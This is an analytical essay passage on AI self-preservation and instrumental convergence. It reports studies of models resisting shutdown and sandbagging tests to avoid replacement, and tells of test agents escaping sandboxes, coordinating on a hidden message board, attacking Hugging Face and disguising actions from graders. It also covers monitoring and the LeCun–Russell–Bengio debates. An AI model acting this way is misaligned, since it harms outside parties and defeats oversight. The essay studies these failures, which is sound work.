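Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored almost a quarter of the shutdown orders it could not verify, but none of those it could. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be sensible distrust of unsigned messages, since any outsider could switch off a model that obeyed all of them. But distrust does not explain all the resistance, because 60.8% of the failures in the developer sessions came after the agent had verified the signature. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, verified one shutdown order and then put it off because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted", which is a very mild form of the coffee robot's motive.

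Zhang and colleagues tested agents in scenarios where a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision that affects the agent itself, such as whether to report its own errors or hand its work to a replacement. They ran 15 models through 142 scenarios, for a total of 6,944 conversations. In 26.4% of the conversations, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and in 70% of those cases the person did not get the outcome they needed. The definition of such actions is broad enough to include handing the decision back to the human, which many employers would welcome and which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases.

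The researchers also compared scenarios that differed only in who stood to lose. Agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when nothing depended on the score. They had no obvious unfinished work to protect. When the researchers asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The same behaviour can therefore come from concern for the agent's own future or for other people, if agents can be said to have concern at all.

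Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in this study, at 64%, although it obeyed nearly every genuine order to stop in Biyani and colleagues' tests. The two findings are compatible because an agent can stop when an operator tells it to and still slant a report on whether the company should keep it, so no single percentage can measure how strongly a model protects itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

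In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must exploit that weakness to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments, with no internet access. Many of them got out, and some attacked Hugging Face's systems.

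OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. The same day, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had met on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

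Many of the agents had tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks were in this group, as were 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already worked out their hidden code, but in a way the test did not allow. They assumed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject the answer, so they went looking for information about the grader, including at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the code.

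The agents' written reasoning shows that they noticed the conflict with their instructions. One observed that the company was an unrelated outside service, then wrote, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Others declined, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% soon joined it.

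On the whole, the agents did not protect themselves. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. The incident is therefore poor evidence for self-preservation, but much better evidence for the resource gathering that instrumental convergence implies. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and information because these would be useful to the group.

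OpenAI named four patterns behind the incident: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. A training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code, which became more frequent during the run. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that it had run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. In a test it designed afterwards, adding the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

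Both reports rest on data that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had only six days on site and could not question the main model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

Companies other than OpenAI have had such problems. The Decoder describes a METR report of May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, with information contributed by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that Google DeepMind watched cheating spread through a group of 100 agents working on maths problems while other agents tried to counter it. These cases show that the behaviour occurs in more than one test, but they do not show how common it is.

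### How LeCun, Bengio and Hinton explain it

LeCun blames the engineering. He told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" but that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". According to Constantin, who reported the interview, LeCun also called the incidents "totally preventable" and thought many AI companies lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity. Eleven days later in Seoul, according to 박, he said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further) to avoid dangerous answers. He argued that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually and in many fields.

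Bengio looks for the cause in training. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. People wrote that text in pursuit of their own goals, and it is full of characters who try to survive and control their circumstances. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage that rewards correct reasoning, completed tasks and answers that human raters like, but raters can fall for flattery or miss a deception. When several agents trained this way have overlapping goals, cooperating helps them reach those goals, which would explain the message board. A larger model with more training is better at finding actions that reach its goals, so Bengio expects worse misbehaviour as models become more capable.

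He also distrusts the current remedies. In *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese press review, 董静 (2026) summarises his warning that companies may only be hiding the problem, because their methods can reward and select AIs that cheat without getting caught.

Hinton's statements that autumn were mostly about future systems. The same review reports that he told the BBC on 10 September that it was not unreasonable to put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at 10%. He added that such a risk is very hard to estimate because people have never made anything smarter than themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his earlier estimate of 10% to 20%. Hinton thinks a sufficiently capable AI would have countless ways to eliminate people, so developers must find out how to build one that does not want to. Field reported that he said in Toronto in November that superintelligence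 was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. His figures are judgements about systems far more capable than the agents of July, and the experiments so far can neither confirm nor refute them.

### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

If LeCun meant the written instructions, he was wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions allowed only one method and warned that any other would fail. Nobody asked the agents to attack another company, and some agents wrote that doing so was out of bounds.

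LeCun was closer to the truth if he meant what the training had rewarded, since OpenAI's training had reinforced cheating and the agents cheated. But then his description also fits Russell's coffee robot, which did harm by pursuing its objective. LeCun means the description to be reassuring, while Russell would see it as the whole problem. The two sides agree on more of the facts than their language suggests, but they still disagree about whether developers can reliably prevent such behaviour and whether it will get worse as agents become more capable.

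LeCun can cite OpenAI's own findings to argue that the attack was preventable. The company estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had already improved that system with this incident in mind when it made the estimate. Before July, the company had tested the sandbox and considered it sound. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the staff who handled a related security alert in July did not know how significant this was. So the attack could have been prevented, but only by people who understood signs that OpenAI's staff missed.

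Better evidence on prevention comes from Anthropic, which tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. This supports LeCun's claim that developers can train such behaviour away. It fits less well with his diagnosis, because the sandbox had weaknesses for both models but only Mythos 5 exploited them often.

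However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. If the proportion was the same in Anthropic's sandbox, the model was unsuspecting in only 4% of cases, and it could have misused outside material in three-quarters of those without pushing the overall rate above 3.1%.

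Nobody knows whether the fall from 39% to 3.1% happened partly because models recognised the tests. In Anthropic's blackmail study, models behaved far better when they believed they were being tested. But Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents they were being evaluated reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning they could read protected themselves even while calling almost every scenario a test. The fall is probably a real improvement, but its size outside the laboratory is uncertain.

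The evidence on whether more capable models misbehave more is mixed. The most capable models Palisade tested resisted shutdown the most. OpenAI's agents tried riskier methods when they spent more effort on reasoning, and serious cheating increased during training. But among the models Zhang and colleagues tested, the newer Gemini 4 Argon protected itself in 4% of conversations, against 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 protected itself much less often than the smaller Haiku 5.5. So more capable models do not necessarily misbehave more often, at least after good alignment training.

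But Bengio's prediction is about severity. If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer while each case does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage still grows tenfold. Models could sabotage a maths test in 2025 and break into a company in July 2026. That change supports Bengio's prediction, although OpenAI had asked the later models to practise hacking and had left out safeguards that LeCun would expect.

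A fairer comparison would put successive models in a sandbox with the same security flaws and safeguards, give them no sign that they are being tested, and record how often they misbehave and how much harm they could do. LeCun's view implies that ordinary improvements in training and security should keep both figures low as models become more capable. Bengio's view implies that the possible harm will grow, even if fewer cases are detected.

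His warning about hidden cheating should be checked with a monitor that developers have never used to train or select their models. If this monitor finds no more cheating than the usual ones do, the warning is much weaker. If it finds more, some of the apparent progress is better concealment. The July agents were already disguising some of their actions, and had done so successfully in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. As far as the investigators could tell, these were small attempts to fool the automated grader rather than people, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

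## Would competent engineers leave out the safeguards?

Russell's coffee robot attacks a human because its designer gave it nothing to value except fetching coffee. LeCun's main reply in the 2019 thread was that no competent designer would make that mistake. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he says the danger would arise only in a "fantasy world" where people are smart enough to build super-intelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compares Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, even though carmakers fit brakes.

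LeCun thought "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behaviour Russell feared. In the Scientific American article that began the argument, he and Zador only mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people, and do not explain how anyone would build it in.

### What a penalty does to the coffee robot

In Russell's model, a delivered coffee is worth 1, and p is the probability that the human switches the robot off first. If p is 0.05 and the robot succeeds at whatever it tries, leaving the human alone is worth 0.95 and disabling the human is worth 1. If the designer subtracts a penalty, c, for harming the human, disabling the human is worth 1 − c. With a penalty of 0.1, that is 0.90, so the one extra term stops the robot from killing the human, as LeCun said it would.

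But the robot can still block its off switch. This hurts nobody and carries no penalty, so it is worth 1. If the designer penalises that too, the robot's best plan is to trick the human into leaving the building.

| Plan | No penalty | Penalty for harm | Penalties for harm and for blocking the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the human | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
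| Block the off switch | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Trick the human into leaving | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty must also be large enough. It deters the robot only if c is larger than p, and p is close to 1 when somebody is already reaching for the switch, so the penalty has to be worth at least one coffee to cover that case. It has to be larger still for the year-long coffee job, in which disabling people gains the robot more than 260 cups.

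A designer could make the penalty enormous, but then the risk of an ordinary accident can stop the robot from working at all. Suppose the robot has a one in 10,000 chance of scalding someone on each trip, and the penalty for harm is 10,000 cups. The expected penalty for a trip is one cup, which is more than the expected gain of 0.95 cups, so the robot stays in the kitchen. Penalising only deliberate harm would avoid this, if the designer could define "deliberate" precisely enough for a machine.

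*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the general pattern. If an AI system's best plan is X and its programmers penalise X, its next choice may be the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. In the entry's main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug the penalties don't cover, and later to paying humans to administer the heroin. After each patch the AI goes back to helpful work, and the problem seems fixed until the AI becomes capable enough to find another way around the penalties.

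The entry also gives three conditions under which this should happen: the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the world is too complicated for anyone to list the alternatives, and the system's makers cannot specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple to meet the second condition. A designer who dislikes the centre square can penalise it and check that no other square works almost as well. LeCun's simple terms should therefore be reliable for machines with few options, including most industrial robots.

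Engineers are less likely to foresee every problem when a machine has many options. Suppose a robot has 100 ways to avoid shutdown, and its engineers have a 99% chance of foreseeing each one. If those chances are independent, the engineers have only a 37% chance of foreseeing all 100, and an optimiser could avoid shutdown using just one they missed. A broader penalty on any loss of human control, whatever the method, would cover all 100 at once, but somebody would have to define human control.

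One reader replied on Arbital that designs which maximise something and then rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties look "totally doomed", so reasonable people will not build them. LeCun had similar faith in competent engineers, but he expected them to use simple safeguard terms, the approach that looked doomed to this reader.

### Russell's examples of bad objectives

Rossi partly sided with LeCun. She asked why anyone would build machines that do not share our values, but she called value alignment "still a research challenge". Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He mentioned Google's photo software, which in 2015 labelled pictures of Black software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as gorillas. When software is trained to make as few errors as possible, that error counts no more than confusing two breeds of dog.

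Russell's main example came from social media, the business of LeCun's employer. Social media companies had built systems to maximise click-through, the proportion of people who click on what they see. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that such a system can learn what a person likes, but it can also raise click-through in a way its makers never intended, by changing the person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. He says more cautiously that this "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism.

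LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this "makes my point for me". He argued that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that its engineers had put that objective into a system that was "not super-smart" but "super-powerful", since it reached billions of people for hours a day.

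This is a good answer to the claim that only fools choose bad objectives, but a weaker one to the claim that only fools would give a bad objective to a super-intelligent machine, because engineers may take more care when the danger is obvious. But LeCun's other examples, early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts, do not help him, because competent engineers built them and found out what was missing after people had died.

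Russell next drew on economics, where an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the smoke from a factory. He described externalities as the things an objective function leaves out, which the system damages while optimising the rest. A government can measure and tax smoke, but the harm of manipulating what people want and believe is much harder to measure. Russell therefore advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people.

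Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a model. Hadfield-Menell was then working at Russell's research centre in Berkeley. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the AI can improve the features in its objective by taking resources from the others. The researchers worked out the exact conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete objective lowers the person's overall wellbeing without limit. An incomplete objective is not always disastrous, but when those conditions hold, a small omission can do unlimited harm.

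Russell's last example was climate change, which he said nobody had designed. He was replying to LeCun's statement that threats to human existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Following the computer scientist Danny Hillis, he treated a fossil-fuel company as a machine with one fixed objective, profit. He said the companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and then "outwitted the rest of the human race" with a campaign to keep burning carbon. He had just attended a scientific meeting on controlling the climate, where the consensus was that technology for reflecting sunlight was too dangerous to develop because the companies would use its existence as an excuse to carry on.

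LeCun did not answer the climate example directly. He had already written that society's occasional failure to correct corporations and governments was "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". That is hard to reconcile with his view that such threats need a designer. Still, oil companies resist correction with help from lobbyists, voters and shareholders. Their history shows that a powerful optimiser can delay its own correction for decades when people help it, but software would have to find such help or resist correction without it.

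### Haste and greed

Richard Mallah, who worked on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, gave a commercial reason to expect missing safeguards. He said that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have a strong incentive to make money from AI before it is safe enough. If he is right, the engineers may know that safeguards are missing.

Bengio was more worried about the people in charge. He asked how anyone could guarantee, even if researchers learn how to prevent accidents, that no single person will act stupidly or, more likely, "greedily for their own power". He pointed out that companies have lied to sell cigarettes and oil. A machine that pursued exactly the objective a foolish or greedy owner chose could do great harm without being super-intelligent.

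The brakes argument does not address Bengio's case, because it holds only if builders want the brakes. Carmakers also fit brakes because the law requires them and because drivers would soon die without them. When a company releases an unsafe AI system, most of the harm may fall on others, and in that respect Mallah and Russell were making the same point. More simply, engineers can also run a system without the safeguards they already have. In July 2026, OpenAI's engineers ran a hacking test without the ordinary safeguards they had for customers, and their agents broke into another company.

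### Can people correct an objective in time?

LeCun did not claim that engineers would get everything right at the start, but he thought they would have to be "rather incompetent" not to include a way of adding new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved. He argued that humanity has corrected bad objectives for millennia, with parents teaching children how to behave and laws giving adults a reason not to steal. He expected machines to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas a law can only threaten punishment.

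Economists have long studied a similar problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the design of AI objectives to the principal–agent problem, in which, for example, an employer sets incentives for a worker whose actions are only partly visible. Russell accepts the resemblance in his essay but notes that a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. This seems to favour LeCun, since the designer does not have to bargain with anyone. But the difference also removes something that incentive schemes rely on, since a badly designed bonus can still do little damage if the worker has a conscience.

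LeCun added that an autonomous system would need a trainable part in its objective, so that its handlers could teach it good behaviour without rewriting code. Much of the industry now does something similar by training models on human ratings. Bengio called these "good points" and agreed that people have far more control over machines than over one another. He hoped that learned values might handle unforeseen cases better than hard rules.

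LeCun's example of correction at work was Facebook, which had limited clickbait and begun to favour posts shared by friends. He called the whole story "unremarkable". Documents that became public two years later make the episode look less reassuring. In January 2018 Facebook introduced a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, to rank what people saw. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company put the first version together in just over a month. Facebook still worked carefully, surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they valued and running three tests before the launch. A like earned a post 1 point, a reaction emoji 5 and a substantial comment 30. For interactions between strangers, the formula multiplied the total by 0.3.

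*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes how publishers and political parties noticed that angry people write a lot of comments and changed what they posted. One Polish party's staff estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists were warning that the ranking rewarded outrage before the end of 2018, and in April 2019 one of them proposed limiting posts that had spread through long chains of resharing. Facebook reduced the effect of such resharing for civic and health information in spring 2020.

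Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed a wider change. Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, by her account, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In other words, the company would correct its objective only if doing so did not much reduce what the objective measured. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told the reporters, "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited."

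LeCun was right that the objective was easy to change. Facebook's engineers replaced it once and then adjusted it several times, and the software did not prevent this. But the replacement, which he offered as evidence that correction works, was already causing new harm when he wrote, though he may not have known about the warnings. The main obstacle to correction was the one Russell had named, a company with its own objective. The documents do not confirm Russell's claim that the algorithm learned to alter people. They show people learning what the algorithm rewarded. Facebook also denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions, which it said had been growing for decades.

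Later testimony supports LeCun's dates. Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that time spent had been a major goal and that the company had focused on other measures since "sometime during 2017". Meta evidently kept tracking time spent closely after it stopped maximising it. A lawyer in another trial showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram, which Meta also owns, rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Zuckerberg replied that time spent was only a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable.

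The law did eventually catch up, as LeCun would expect. The jury in that trial found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and she was awarded $6 million (Fortune, 2026). Meta is appealing (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on its platforms to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Many of those states had sued in 2023, and such a delay is tolerable when society survives the harm.

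### What LeCun thought everyone accepted

Near the end of the thread LeCun listed four points on which he thought he and Russell might agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- People must therefore be able to update objective functions.
- They must do so whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children.

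The first point is a large concession from someone who had said simple terms would easily prevent the trouble. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports the next two points, because in it, letting the person update the AI's objective over time can produce better results than leaving the objective unchanged.

LeCun then said the real disagreement was whether anyone was likely to accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective that was both badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable". He evidently found this far-fetched, since an engineer would have to forget to make the objective changeable.

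The coffee robot suggests how "somehow" might happen. Suppose p is the probability that somebody reprograms the robot to make tea. Under its current objective, that is as bad as being switched off, because no coffee arrives either way. The calculation is the same, so the robot has a reason to prevent the change. Its engineers may have built a good mechanism for updating the objective, but a capable enough robot would try to stop them from using it. LeCun's list leaves out this step, which is open to dispute because some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

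Bengio had raised it earlier, in milder terms. He thought that some future AI might surpass people in ways that "could foil our attempts" to set its objective, though probably not soon. He also replied to the list itself, writing that when only weak humans had bad objectives, the damage was limited and local. A more powerful agent can exploit a gap in its objective more easily and do more damage, so people have less time and less warning to react. Bengio doubted that people would still be able to see a harm and then fix it, as LeCun's method requires.

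### A 99.9% chance of success

Midway through the thread, Bengio suggested that the quarrel might come down to attitude. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people could fix value alignment, he said, while Russell was unwilling to risk human existence on those odds.

The one in 1,000 figure was Bengio's own, and neither side adopted it. If it means a single chance that everyone dies, the expected loss is about eight million lives, which most governments would pay a great deal to prevent. If it applies separately to each powerful system, and the risks are independent, the chance that 1,000 such systems are all safe is only 37%.

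Bengio's summary was generous, but it obscured how far apart LeCun's and Russell's estimates of the risk were. LeCun thought the dangerous behaviour was easy to avoid. Russell wrote that there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and building them into a machine. He wanted machines that remain uncertain about what people want and avoid changing things whose value is unclear. Two people with the same tolerance for risk would still disagree if one thought the usual method was nearly certain to work and the other thought it was nearly certain to fail.

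### A machine to stop the machine

LeCun argued that if the safeguards failed, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the rogue one. Given similar computing resources, he wrote, the second machine would "win every time", because "specialized machines always beat general ones". In a comment that only the Parlons Futur copy includes, he said slightly more cautiously that it would "almost certainly succeed". He compared it to a virus, which can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He also argued that a smarter machine would need more space and power, which would make it easier to attack.

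This proposal has two advantages over penalty terms. A defender that makes an attack likely to fail can deter even a robot with no safeguards in its objective. It also does not need a complete list of forbidden methods if it can recognise an attack.

LeCun's reasons for expecting the defender to win are much weaker. Specialised machines do well at narrow tasks, but stopping a rogue AI may not be a narrow task. The defender would have to deal with whatever its opponent tried, from breaking into computers to deceiving the staff, and would need to know almost as much. The virus comparison can just as easily support Russell. If a simple attacker can kill a far more intelligent victim, then a rogue machine could kill people without being cleverer than they are. LeCun also assumed "similar computing resources", but the rogue may already have gathered more, as it would try to do if the instrumental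 convergence thesis is right.

Zador suggested armed protector robots as a solution. Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying" and added that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would presumably approve. Bengio objected that the defenders would have weapons from the start and that their own objectives might be wrong.

LeCun answered that defensive AIs would resemble police rather than soldiers, with jurisdiction "strictly" over AI systems and none over humans. But that limit would itself be a safeguard in the defender's objective. If engineers can write such limits reliably, they hardly need a defender, and if they can't, the defender may be dangerous too. Like the coffee robot, the defender would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't stop rogue machines once it is off.

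In the thread, LeCun supported his claim of certain victory only with that sentence about specialised machines and the virus. Nobody asked him for evidence or showed that he was wrong.

### Can one AI set another's objective?

When Bengio suggested that an advanced AI might foil attempts to set its objective, LeCun replied that people could build a similarly powerful AI to set it for them. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Bengio had helped to introduce in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that improve by training against each other. The generator makes, for example, pictures of faces, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real photographs. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, so the discriminator in effect gives it an objective that no human had to write down.

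Bengio answered that learned judges of this kind "tend to be biased". His example was actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the resulting reward. Training makes an action more likely in proportion to R − b, where R is the reward the actor received and b is the critic's prediction. Since b is the same whichever action the actor takes, an error in b does not, on average, change which action training favours. A good prediction only makes learning less erratic. If the critic's prediction replaced R as the objective, the actor would learn to choose actions the critic rated highly, even when those ratings were wrong.

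The same thing happens in a GAN if the discriminator stops learning. The generator finds the one picture that scores best and produces it over and over, unless its designers also reward variety. Bengio concluded that research on learned moral objectives had "lots of unknown unknowns".

Later experiments support him on the main point. To train language models, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. This learned critic does serve as the objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly for a reward model's score. Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised language models to score well on the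 imitations, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept rising.

One method they tested was to generate many answers and keep the one that the imitation scored highest. For this method the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. When d reaches 10 the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's.

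Some of the findings are more encouraging for LeCun. The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so developers can estimate how much true improvement to expect. Larger language models also did not exploit the reward model noticeably more than smaller ones. This is some evidence against Bengio's suggestion that smarter agents find it easier to cheat, although the task was only to write answers that scored well.

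*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that do not use a separate reward model. Removing the reward model therefore does not solve the problem. The paper also notes that earlier work often took the learned objective as given, without examining how much optimisation the human judgements behind it could support.

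LeCun could fairly reply that a discriminator is supposed to keep learning, and that a critic people update often should be harder to exploit than a fixed one. But a discriminator has a plentiful supply of real photographs to learn from, while a critic of an advanced AI would need new, correct judgements about the AI's behaviour, including plans too complicated for people to assess. LeCun did not say where those judgements would come from.

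## What did the 2023 Munk Debate and the exchanges around it settle?

In 2019 Bengio's position was between Russell's and LeCun's. By June 2023 he was arguing at a debate in Toronto that AI threatens human existence, and LeCun was arguing against him. The debate showed how little LeCun and Mitchell agree with each other, and LeCun made a prediction specific enough to check. But Bengio and LeCun's exchanges that year did not settle how large the danger is, and the audience's vote is too weak to show which side persuaded more people.

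### Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers before the debate. Bengio told him that recent advances had changed his mind about the danger of superhuman AI, and that they had come from more computing power and data rather than new science. People who expect AI to need several new ideas can assume there is plenty of time, because new ideas come slowly. Bengio could no longer assume this after scale alone had produced GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

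He still thought GPT-4 lacked what he called System 2, the deliberate thinking in which people examine an idea before they voice it. It had only something like intuition, he said, and blurted out its answers. Many researchers were working on the gap, and he guessed that closing it would take anywhere from a few years to decades. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning before they act, so part of what he thought was missing came quickly.

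Bengio also told Griffiths that he should have paid more attention to the link between intelligence and power, which he had thought through only in the previous few months. Otherwise, his account of why a machine might turn against people was the argument from instrumental convergence. He knew that argument well from the 2019 thread, so his estimate of the time left had probably changed most.

But Bengio said he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because societies act slowly, as they have on climate change. Suppose that making such AI safe takes 15 years of work, and that the AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 20 years from now. Work that starts today has a two-in-three chance of finishing too late, and work that starts in five years is certain to. This example shows why Bengio worried even though the date was uncertain, but LeCun would deny that the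 work can usefully start before there is a design.

LeCun and Bengio gave Hinton's reasons at second hand in the same interviews. LeCun, a friend since the 1980s, said Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" that spring. Hinton had thought human-level AI might be 50 or 100 years off and now thought it was perhaps 20. Bengio added Hinton's argument that digital computers can share what they learn in a way that people can't. If 1,000 copies of a program each study something different for a day and pool the results, every copy gets the benefit of almost three years' study. Disputing Hinton's dates does not answer this argument, because the difference between machines and brains would matter whenever machines reached human level.

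### Why LeCun did not change his

GPT-4 did not surprise LeCun much. He told Griffiths that the public sees sudden jumps because companies launch products on particular days, while researchers had seen the important progress two or three years earlier. He conceded that exponential growth in computing had gone on longer than expected, but he thought it must eventually level off, as all exponential growth does.

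LeCun disagreed with Hinton about whether an intelligent system would want to dominate anyone, and he repeated his argument from 2019, including the example of orangutans. He did not say that human-level AI was far away, and Bengio listed him among the experts who thought that machines smarter than people could come in just a few years.

He also made a newer argument, that people will not build AI if they cannot make it safe. He cited the nuclear-powered cars of the 1950s and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, as ideas that people gave up because they were too dangerous. Orion is a doubtful precedent. A series of nuclear explosions was to propel the spacecraft, and the project ended in the mid-1960s, after governments had signed a treaty banning such explosions in the atmosphere and in space. This legal restraint is closer to what Bengio and Tegmark wanted than to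 engineers losing interest on their own.

In the interview, LeCun called LLMs like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would still be unsafe if they reached human-level intelligence by growing larger. He was calm because he thought they lacked essential components. He bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan.

The bet runs until June 2028. With about eighteen months left, LeCun looks likely to lose, since the most capable agents are still LLMs, which developers have given some ability to reason and plan. If he does lose, he will have a reason to worry, on his own premises, that was absent in 2023. In Seoul in October 2026, as 박 reports, he said instead that developers can fine-tune LLMs to avoid dangerous answers. He can hold both views if fine-tuning is good enough for weak systems and LLMs are bound to stay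 weak. But then his reassurance still depends on his forecast about LLMs, which has done badly so far.

### The motion and the speakers

The debate took place on 22 June 2023 before a sold-out audience at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Griffiths used Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

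Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) gives the fullest comparison of the four positions. Von Wendt favours the motion and admits he is heavily biased, but Bengio read the piece and corrected it. The table draws on the corrected version.

| Speaker | Superhuman AI in the foreseeable future? | Probability of existential catastrophe | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
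| Tegmark | Yes | Above 10% | Nobody has a plan for controlling something this powerful |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | No figure | People could misuse such machines or lose control of them |
| LeCun | Yes, though important elements are missing | About that of an asteroid wiping us out | People will build AI in safe steps and keep it docile |
| Mitchell | No | No figure, but negligible | The danger is speculation without scientific evidence |

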